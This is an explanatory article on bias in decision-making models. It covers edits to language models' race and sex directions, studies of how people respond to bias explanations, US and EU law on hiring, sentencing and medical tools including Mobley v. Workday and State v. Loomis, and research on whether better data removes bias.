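A further test makes this more convincing. The researchers replaced the names with an alumni group from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced this gap too, although the scenarios used to find the directions were unrelated to those colleges. That suggests the models were inferring race from the college. Still, a direction built from names may also capture other things the names suggest, such as social class.

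The evidence is incomplete because the researchers read the reasoning of commercial models but could edit only open ones. The edit also doesn't explain why training produced a preference in this direction. It worked because the researchers knew which two attributes to look for. Like concept activation, it would not have revealed QwQ's preference for Spanish speakers unless someone had thought to test for it.

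### What people do with an explanation

*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people would use evidence of bias when an explanation contained it. The study's 350 participants judged whether applicants for small loans would repay on time, with help from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. In each round of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women.

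Some participants saw each applicant's sex, while others instead saw the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. Some participants in each group also saw a chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered the prediction.

Participants were more likely to call the model unfair than those without a chart when their chart showed sex counting against women, but not when it showed attendance at a women's college counting against applicants. In both cases, people with charts approved fewer women than people without them, so even those who could see the bias followed it more closely. One participant justified the model's bias against an applicant from a women's college by saying she "didn't go to a good college".

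The researchers then told participants that the model was biased, and told some of them which colleges women mostly attended. Among people whose charts included universities, this raised the approval rate for women relative to men. The disclosure mostly undid the harm from the chart, but these participants' decisions were still not significantly fairer than those of people who had seen neither a chart nor a disclosure.

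"Fairer" is hard to interpret here because the researchers made up the applicants' sex and assigned it so that late payment really was more common among women. Following the model therefore made participants more accurate, so a person who cared only about repayment had a reason to follow it. The experiment is better evidence that people overlook stand-ins than that charts make them prejudiced.

Noticing a protected attribute can also lead people to overrule correct predictions. Schoeffer (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied people who predicted occupations from short biographies with a model's help. Gallaga, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, reports that these participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the model when the explanation highlighted words about gender than when it highlighted words relevant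 to the job. Those corrections were no more accurate than the others, so the highlighted gender words made people suspicious without helping them recognize wrong predictions.

Even experts may miss a model's bias when they see explanations of its predictions. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave hospital clinicians nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for diagnoses. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw explanations with the model's predictions and 231 did not. A normal model with explanations raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reverse this loss. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations openly highlighted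 irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* that explanations work better when they state the bias outright instead of leaving people to infer it. They asked 48 people without legal expertise to grant or deny parole, using profiles based on the Broward County data. Participants decided alone, with a model's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart showing how biased the model was against one race. The recommendations and charts were simulated.

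The gaps between races were smallest with the chart. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and the researchers measured the size of each person's gap regardless of its direction. With few decisions, such gaps are large by chance. The last column below shows the average gap expected from someone who tossed a coin for every case.

| Condition | People of each race who did not reoffend | Reported gap in false positive rate, in points | Gap from coin tosses, in points |
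|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 2 | 39.6 | 37.5 |
| With recommendations | 4 | 19.8 | 27.3 |
| With recommendations and chart | 8 | 17.0 | 19.6 |

The unequal numbers of decisions across conditions seem to have mattered, because coin tosses produce most of the reported improvement with no change in anyone's fairness. Daish and colleagues had concluded from a simulation before the study that the numbers would not matter. The chart also didn't significantly reduce how often participants agreed with the model. Stating the bias may still help, as it did for some of Goyal's participants, but a convincing test would need the same number of decisions in every condition.

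## What have courts and regulators done about these tools?

Under American employment law, a hiring practice can be illegal because of its results, even if no one can explain how it works. This should help people rejected by a model whose formula is secret or whose explanations leave out the bias. But by early December 2026, no American court had decided whether a commercial résumé screener discriminates. In the most closely watched case, *Mobley v. Workday*, the court has not reached that question after nearly four years.

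### Intent, results and the four-fifths rule

The simplest breach of the law is disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal lawsuit over software allegedly programmed to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. A model that learns from past hiring to penalize certain applicants doesn't fit this category well, because it can do so without anyone intending it.

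The second category, disparate impact, comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests for its better jobs. In that state, 34% of White men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees who had joined before the requirement did the work well without diplomas. The Supreme Court held that the company had broken the Civil Rights Act of 1964 even if it meant no harm, and Congress wrote the principle into the Act in 1991. A case now has up to three steps:

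1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a significant disadvantage for a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with "business necessity".
3. The applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer with less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Age discrimination falls under a separate statute with an easier defence. The employer needs only a reasonable factor other than age.

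Federal guidelines from 1978 offer a rule of thumb for the first step:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate

A ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. In the example with 2,000 applicants, the managers hired 40% of the men and 25% of the women, a ratio of 0.63. The model trained on their decisions hired half the men and no women, so its ratio was zero.

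The rule is less useful when most candidates pass. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo returned "yes" for about 92% of candidates with White names and 90% of those with Black names. The ratio is 0.98, although the model rejected candidates with Black names about a quarter more often. Under the guidelines, smaller gaps can still count as adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, so a ratio above 0.8 doesn't clear an employer.

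Bad labels matter most at the second step. Employers often defend a test by showing that it predicts performance at work. A model that has copied managers' prejudice can meet that standard if the same managers rated the performance, and Barocas and Selbst warned that the model might be lawful for that reason.

The third step offers a way around the problem. Obermeyer and colleagues retrained a health-care model on a better label, and the new model selected far more Black patients while identifying almost as much avoidable cost as before. An applicant who did the same with a hiring model would have a strong alternative to show the court, but would need the employer's data to build it.

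### Federal agencies step back

Rejected applicants rarely have data on how often hiring software selects people from different groups, but the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, can demand it. In 2023 the EEOC published guidance that applied the four-fifths rule to hiring software. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is generally treated as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often. In 2024 the EEOC supported Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, which alleges that the company's applicant-screening software discriminates.

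The agency took the guidance down in January 2025. That April, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to give disparate impact low priority. The EEOC then told its staff to close pending disparate impact complaints by the end of September, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own rules against disparate impact in programmes that receive federal money.

According to the order, fear of disparate impact claims pushes employers to balance their workforces by race, and so to treat individuals unfairly. The tension in the law is real, because an employer who changes a test to protect one group may disadvantage someone in another. But the retreat from such claims especially hinders cases about trained models, where an applicant can seldom prove intent and results may be the only evidence.

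An executive order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue employers for disparate impact. States can also enforce their own laws, but both have to act without the EEOC's investigators.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday's software handles job applications for more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday and been rejected each time. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Software could infer his race, sex and approximate age from his résumé, which lists his 1995 graduation from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college.

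The law Mobley relied on covers employers and employment agencies, and Workday says it is neither. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, according to the law firm Proskauer. He then added the argument that Workday acts as the employers' agent. The EEOC argued that Workday was both an employment agency and an agent, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

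On 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin accepted as plausible the theory that a hiring software vendor can be liable as an employer's agent. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) notes that the federal statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one. A vendor that takes over the job of rejecting applicants must therefore obey the same law as the employer, whether a person or a program does the rejecting. Lin gave the example of a vendor that screens out everyone from historically Black colleges without the employers' knowledge. If agents weren't liable, nobody would be held responsible for that intentional discrimination.

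She also limited which software makers count as an employer's agent. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort workers by birthdate and drop everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because the employer alone would choose whom to drop. Workday could be liable because its tools allegedly recommend some people and reject others.

Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. Under the precedent she applied, knowing that a policy harms a group is not the same as intending the harm. A company that discovered its model was rejecting more women and kept using it would not be liable for intentional discrimination for that reason alone.

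At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so none of this was a finding that Workday's software is biased. Lin inferred a possible link between the software and the rejections from the number and timing of the rejections, the allegation of biased training data, and outside research. The complaint also cited Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool.

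The number of rejections is weaker evidence of discrimination than it looks. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report, gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024 as more than 356 million applications through Workday and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. An applicant with that chance each time would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row, but for an applicant with a 1% chance each time, the probability would be more than a third, even without discrimination.

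A clue to race on a résumé also doesn't show which candidates a model will favour. Karvonen and Marks found that language models favoured candidates who mentioned alumni groups from Howard or Morehouse. Those models were different from Workday's, so the result doesn't clear Workday, but it shows why the case needs evidence about the company's own tools.

#### The age collective

On 16 May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020. It covers them only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected them automatically.

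The standard for this step is lenient. Mobley only had to make substantial allegations that the members faced a common policy, and the main consequence of meeting the standard was that other applicants would receive notice of the case. Workday objected that the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people, because its customers had rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period. Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

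She also rejected the argument that members had to be qualified for every job they sought. To seek an order stopping the practice, they need only show that it made them compete on unequal terms and that they intend to apply again. Their qualifications could still matter when the court considers awarding money.

Workday called the decision a "preliminary, procedural ruling" that rested on allegations, according to the television station KEYT. That description is fair. HR Dive reports that the company then tried to exclude applicants scored by its HiredScore product from the collective, but Lin ordered it to list the customers that had switched on AI features.

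#### The rulings of 2026

In March 2026 Lin held that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims about age. Two federal appeals courts in other regions have ruled that applicants can't, so Workday's arguments against such claims are stronger than Bussing suggests in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, which calls them "sketchy". If the appeals court for California agreed with those two courts, the federal age claim would fail no matter how biased the software was. Workday asked to appeal the question to that court immediately, and Lin refused in July, according to Law360's docket for *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

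Between those two decisions, on 22 June, she allowed claims under California's discrimination law, even for people who live outside the state. This gives the plaintiffs a route that doesn't depend on federal law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.

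Lin also let one plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, pursue a disability claim. The plaintiff alleges that hiring software can infer poor health from employment gaps for medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment. The judge dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants and struck a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

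Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". The allegation is that qualifications such as a college or a graduation year stand in for those traits, so Workday's description doesn't answer it, even if it is true.

#### The filings of November 2026

On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs suing Workday asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants in claims of discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. They allege that Workday trains its AI on data about employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce old biases. Workday disputes this.

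Workday replied with two filings on 10 November, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In one, it opposes the classes, which it says would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. Workday argues that two firms built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on.

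In the other filing, Workday asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argues that for the great majority, there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also says the data obtained for the case contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on causation. The court has not ruled on these arguments.

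One of the arguments concerns the applicants' own accounts. Workday says they report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applications fail everywhere, so a list of failures can't show whether the software made them more common among older people. A better test would use rejection rates:

effect of the software = (older − younger, feature on) − (older − younger, feature off)

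If older applicants did 5 points worse than younger ones at employers without the feature and 9 points worse at employers with it, the software might account for the 4-point difference. Employers that buy such features may differ in other ways, so that estimate would still need checking.

The test requires ages, which employers often avoid recording, partly to avoid discrimination claims. This makes discrimination harder to measure. In 2025, Lin suggested that graduation years could substitute for ages when deciding whom to notify. Auditors could also use graduation years to check whether a model had inferred people's ages from them.

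Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. The hearing concerns whether the plaintiffs can proceed as a group.

### State v. Loomis

Criminal defendants have challenged the tools' secrecy more directly. Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with driving the car in a 2013 drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk. The judge mentioned the rating, ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

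Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. The company keeps its formula secret, so he could not check whether the score was accurate. The score is also based on statistics about groups rather than on him, and it takes sex into account.

Wisconsin's Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in July 2016. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers that went into the score, that the judge had weighed other facts about him, and that considering sex makes the predictions more accurate.

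The first reason is the weakest, because a defendant can confirm every answer and still receive a wrong score. This could have happened in the Netherlands, where the probation services ran OxRec with a wrong weight and two formulas swapped. The third reason has some support from Broward County, where a high rating overstated women's risk.

The court did restrict how judges use COMPAS. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. They may consider it when deciding whether a person can live safely under supervision. Any presentence report containing the scores must also warn the judge that:

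- the company treats the method of calculation as a trade secret;
- the scores describe groups and can't identify a particular person as high-risk;
- some studies have asked whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a study validating it for Wisconsin;
- the developers made it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

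These warnings urge caution but don't specify how much a judge should adjust a score or in which direction. In Broward County, COMPAS slightly understated Black defendants' chance of rearrest but also gave more false alarms about them. A judge who lowered Black defendants' scores in response to the third warning would reduce the false alarms but make the scores less accurate predictions of rearrest. Evidence from hiring also suggests that doubts about a tool may have little effect on decisions, since participants who called an AI system's recommendations poor still tended to follow them.

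According to the fourth warning, nobody had done the necessary research. Wisconsin's court required only that judges be told this. Two years later, in *Ewert v. Canada*, Canada's Supreme Court held that a prison service had broken the law by neglecting such research.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge had said it would have been the same without COMPAS. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case. In 2017, the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

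### Decision tools in medicine

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids health programmes that receive federal money to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. In May 2024 the US health department issued a rule applying this ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers paper charts as well as software. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals and insurers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use any of those characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

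Checking whether a tool uses race as an input works well for older medical formulas that adjust a result by race, but less well for trained models. The cost-predicting algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so a hospital making this check would have missed it. The hospital would also miss an X-ray model that receives only the image, although such a model may be able to infer race. The rule's general ban on discrimination still covers both tools, but someone must first suspect that they discriminate.

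The duties fall on the organisations that use a tool, and a developer that receives no federal health money has none. What counts as reasonable depends partly on a hospital's size and on what the developer has told it. Patients may struggle to enforce the rule themselves. Section 1557 builds on the main statute on race and federal funding, and the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private people can't sue over disparate impact under that statute.

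In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but left its duties on decision tools in place. The effect of those duties now depends largely on a federal government that has turned away from disparate impact.

### New York's audits and Connecticut's defence ban

New York City tried to make employers check for bias before anyone sues. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability, and the law sets no ratio at which a tool fails.

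The required calculations can also miss a severe bias. If a tool selects people, the auditor compares each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

The model in the example with 2,000 applicants gives 0.8 to 500 qualified men, 0.5 to 500 qualified women and zero to everyone else. The median score is 0.25, midway between 0 and 0.5. Half the men and half the women score above it, so the impact ratio is 1. But a company that fills 500 posts from the top of the list hires no women, so an audit at the cut-off the company uses would give a ratio of zero.

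Many employers may fall outside the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output replaces or overrides human judgment, or counts for more than any other factor. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide for itself that it needs no audit.

Fines run up to $1,500 a violation, and each day can count as a separate violation, but enforcement has been weak. The state comptroller's December 2025 audit found that the city's consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. Few candidates would know to complain anyway, since an employer that ignores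 the law also doesn't send them the required notice.

Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, in effect since 1 October 2026, stops employers from defending themselves against a discrimination claim by arguing that AI made the decision, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Mills calls this the strictest such provision in any American state. A rejected applicant still has to prove that the decision was discriminatory.

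### European duties to curate and explain

The European Union's AI Act regulates the data used to train high-risk systems. These include most software that screens job applicants, assesses the risk of reoffending or triages emergency patients, along with many diagnostic devices. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases and gaps, and to use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on and the places where it will be used. For example, a formula fitted to Swedish prisoners would need justification before Dutch probation officers could use it on suspects.

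Article 10 also requires developers to state what they assume their data measure. This can expose a poor proxy, which checking for missing groups would not. A developer who had to write down that medical costs measure illness might notice the problem, but the article can't supply a better measure where none exists, as when arrests are used to measure crime. In strictly limited circumstances, developers may also use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, which partly addresses the problem illustrated by Workday's lack of age data.

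These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and criminal justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

For many of these high-risk systems, Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the system significantly affects them. The organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Its start date remains 2 August 2026, but Article 86 depends on the classification of high-risk systems, which the postponement covers. It is therefore uncertain how much people can demand under it before December 2027.

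The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. In case C-203/22, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too low. Dun & Bradstreet withheld its method as a trade secret. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that people in her position are entitled to an intelligible account of how the firm used their data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data about her would have changed the outcome might be.

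Under EU law, a company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or judge, who weighs the secret against the person's rights. Wisconsin's court let the company keep its secret without any such inspection. The European right covers only automated decisions, and a different EU law governs data used in prosecutions and sentencing.

An explanation of one decision also can't show how a model treats groups. Suppose a rejected applicant learns that she would have got an interview if she had attended a different college. If hers was a women's college, she might suspect sex discrimination, but she would need other applicants' results to prove that women did worse.

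### People still without a remedy

As of early December 2026, no reported American or EU judgment had compensated applicants for a bias that a hiring model learned from its data. The iTutorGroup settlement concerned age limits that someone had allegedly programmed. In Britain, the 1988 finding against St George's medical school led to places for three people, but the school's computer program also followed rules that a person had written.

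No court has ruled in favour of patients whom the cost-predicting algorithm passed over, either. Most would find it hard to bring a case, because hospitals don't usually tell people that they were screened for an extra-care program and not selected. Defendants could at least learn their COMPAS scores, but no court has reduced a sentence because arrest records made one group look more dangerous than it was. To prove that, a defendant would need a measure of actual offending, which the developers also lacked.

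## Does better data remove the bias?

Better data removes a bias when it fixes the fault that caused it. Obermeyer and colleagues shrank the racial gap in the cost algorithm by changing its label, and Daneshjou and colleagues closed the performance gap between light and dark skin by fine-tuning two models on more varied photographs. Either fix would have done little for the other problem, so a developer needs to find out what is wrong with the existing data before paying for more.

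### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a model's error on each group into three parts. They define these parts by supposing that someone trained the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size, and compared its predictions with the best ones that the recorded features allow.

- Noise is the error that even the best predictions would contain, because the features don't settle the outcome.
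- Bias, here in the statistician's neutral sense, is the error that arises when the models' typical prediction differs from the best one, often because the model is too simple to fit the group.
- Variance is the error that arises when individual models stray from the typical prediction, because each learned from different people.

For a group a, with N for noise, B for bias and V for variance,

error of group a = Nₐ + Bₐ + Vₐ

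and the gap between groups 0 and 1 is

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

Suppose a diagnostic model is wrong about 8% of men and 20% of women.

| Part of the error | Men | Women | Difference, in points | What can shrink it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 6% | 10% | 4 | New measurements |
| Bias | 1% | 3% | 2 | A more flexible model |
| Variance | 1% | 7% | 6 | More examples |
| Total | 8% | 20% | 12 | |

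More examples could remove at most half of this gap. Chen and colleagues also prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can equalise the errors without new information unless it makes avoidable mistakes. (For yes-or-no predictions the terms carry weights, because straying from a bad typical prediction can be an improvement.)

A developer can't observe the three parts directly, but can train the model on larger and larger samples and plot each group's error. The curve usually has the form

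error of group a with n examples = αₐ × n^(−βₐ) + δₐ

The first term shrinks as n grows. The second, δₐ, is what would remain with unlimited data of the same kind.

Chen and colleagues tested this on American census records of 32,561 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. Their model did not use sex as an input, but it still missed 45% of the women above that line and 39% of the men, and it wrongly placed 3% of lower-earning women and 11% of lower-earning men above it. Increasing the training examples from 1,000 to 10,000 cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. They estimated that with unlimited data this gap would settle at about 4 percentage points and the gap in false positive rates at about 8. The measured gap in false positive rates was already about 8 points, so more records of the same kind would not reduce it. Chouldechova's formula shows why we should expect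 gaps like these from a calibrated model when more men than women earn over $50,000.

They then looked for places where a new measurement might help. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women but only 16% of the men. In all other occupations the figures were 54% and 46%. The "executive or managerial" category may cover too wide a range of jobs to predict women's pay well. If so, finer job categories would narrow the gap, though they didn't test this. The exact numbers shouldn't be given much weight, because later work found that fairness results on this data set depend heavily on the $50,000 cutoff for high earnings.

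A second experiment shows the risk of judging data by how many people it includes from each group. It used a model to predict deaths among 25,879 intensive-care patients in Boston from their clinical notes. White patients made up 71% of the data, but the predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up 3%. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups.

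Chen and colleagues deliberately leave prejudiced labels out of their analysis, and their method would mistake the prejudice for noise. In the example with 2,000 applicants, the managers hired 80% of the qualified men and half of the qualified women. The best possible guess about whom they hired is wrong for 100 of the 1,000 men and 250 of the 1,000 women. The method would count this whole 15-point gap in error rates as noise, which Chen and colleagues recommend reducing by measuring something new about the applicants. If the company discovered that the managers had turned down exactly the qualified women who had children, recording parenthood would eliminate the noise for women, but the model would then reject mothers.

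### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

Even a fix suited to the problem in the data may work only where that data was collected. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested this on six chest X-ray datasets.

| Collection | Place | X-rays | Records race |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | Yes |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | Yes |
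| ChestX-ray14 | Bethesda, Maryland | 112,120 | No |
| SIIM | Bethesda, Maryland | 11,582 | No |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 144,478 | No |
| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 6,354 | No |

They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston images, varying the finding to predict, the patient attribute to equalise, the training method and its settings. Ordinary training left large gaps. For example, the rate at which the networks missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80.

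Some of the other methods gave more weight to groups on which the network performed poorly. Others used adversarial training, in which a second network predicts the patient's group from the first network's internal features, and training penalises the first network when the prediction is correct. Both approaches could close the gap on Boston images with little loss of overall accuracy. But among models that predict "no finding", those with more equal error rates had less equal calibration, as the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues would suggest.

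The researchers then tried the networks on the other collections. Networks that were accurate in Boston were generally accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable, so a hospital that buys a corrected model can't know in advance whether its fairness will carry over. In five of the 16 combinations of finding and attribute, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, the correlation was positive but weak. Fairness carried over at least moderately well in the other eight, and in one of them (fluid around the lungs, compared by age) the correlation was 0.98.

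Using a model at a different hospital can affect groups unequally. A network trained at Stanford misclassified ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate there. In Boston, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much each network's internal features revealed about a patient's age, sex or race. Networks whose features revealed more had larger gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five cases the article details. This correlation doesn't prove that diagnostic models use such information, but it is better evidence than the earlier finding that networks can learn to recognise race.

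The finding can still help a developer who has only one hospital's data and must choose a model without seeing how it will do elsewhere. Across 42 tests on outside data, choosing the network that encoded the least demographic information gave smaller gaps on average than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original hospital's data. Of the training methods, an adversarial one was the fairest on outside data. Karvonen and Marks used a similar idea when they edited race and sex out of language models' internal states. The article's tiny p-values overstate the certainty of these comparisons, because they seem to come from resampling the same 42 tests. Stanford's is the only outside dataset that records race, so the evidence on racial gaps comes from a single transfer between two American hospitals.

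Removing demographic information can also be a mistake. For example, a model that predicts breast cancer should include the patient's sex. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend that hospitals keep checking a model's results for each group after they start using it.

### Interviewing people the records don't cover

An employer's data shows how applicants performed only if the employer interviewed them. A model trained on that data therefore favours familiar kinds of applicant, and the next round of data contains even more of them. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) compared such a model with one that deliberately selects less familiar applicants to learn about them, using 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science.

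Both models estimate an applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed. The first, which only exploits past records, picks the highest estimates. The second adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance + 1.96 × uncertainty of the estimate

Suppose a firm has interviewed 400 economics graduates and hired 48 of them (12%), and has interviewed 20 music graduates and hired 2 (10%). The exploiting model goes by hiring rate alone, so it picks economics graduates. The exploring model adds a bonus of twice the standard error to each rate. The standard error of a share p observed in n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.6 percentage points for economics graduates and 6.7 for music graduates. Their scores are then about 15% and 23%, so the model picks music graduates. If the firm interviews 80 more music graduates and hires only three, their score drops to about 9% and the model goes back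 to picking economics graduates. The real model calculates uncertainty from the whole résumé and gives larger bonuses to unusual combinations of features.

Li and colleagues trained both models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then used them to select applicants from January 2018 to April 2019. Each model selected as many people as the recruiters had interviewed. About 13% of the applicants in that period were Black or Hispanic.

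| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share | Share of women | Estimated share whom the firm would hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Exploiting model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

Both models greatly outperformed the recruiters by the firm's standard, but the exploiting model more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic applicants, while the exploring model more than doubled it. A quota did worse than exploration. When the researchers made the exploiting model match the make-up of the applicant pool, its estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%. They attribute this to timing, because the quota required roughly one Black or Hispanic applicant from every batch of 100, however strong or weak the batch was.

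But nobody got an interview because of these models, so for people the recruiters had rejected, Li and colleagues inferred the outcome from interviewed applicants with similar résumés. That would overstate the models' performance if recruiters were good at spotting weaknesses that don't appear in the data. The firm assigned applications to recruiters at random, so Li and colleagues could check this by comparing strict recruiters with lenient ones. If recruiters could spot such weaknesses, the strict ones should have chosen better people, and they didn't.

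Random assignment also allowed a more direct test on borderline applicants, whom only a lenient recruiter would interview. The firm hired 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring model and 6.3% of those with low scores. Given the wide margins of error, that difference could be due to chance, so the threefold advantage in the table needs a live trial before anyone relies on it.

A live system might also explore less. The researchers could update the model only with outcomes for people whom the recruiters had also interviewed, so its uncertainty and its bonuses stayed higher for longer. The Black and Hispanic share didn't decline over the 16 months, but neither model showed clear signs of learning in that time.

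Exploration can fill gaps in the sample, but it doesn't correct bias in the label, which here was whether the firm offered the applicant a job and the applicant accepted. If interviewers undervalue Black applicants, the exploring model will select more of them for interviews, record more rejections and gradually lower their scores. Job performance would be a useful check, but the firm had ratings for only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data.

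### What happens when the race column goes

Deleting protected attributes is the easiest repair and one of the least reliable. The census model that missed more women had no column for sex. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and sex from the exploring model, the Black and Hispanic share of its selections fell from 24% to 14% and the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%, a shift few people would have predicted. Most applicants were Asian, so when the model used race, that common trait reduced their bonuses. Without it, their less common schooling and work histories made them look more unfamiliar. The estimated quality of the selections also fell slightly.

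Leaving out demographic data can also prevent an auditor from measuring bias. Calculating a false negative rate for women requires each person's prediction, outcome and sex. If sex isn't recorded, adding more records won't help. Four of the six X-ray collections can't be used to measure a racial gap because they don't record race. This is also why Workday's lack of data on ages matters so much in the lawsuit over its screening software.

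A developer can exclude an attribute from the model and still store it in the dataset. Chen and colleagues didn't give their model each person's sex, but they could measure the gap between men and women only because the census had recorded it. A company could store the column separately and give access only to its auditors.

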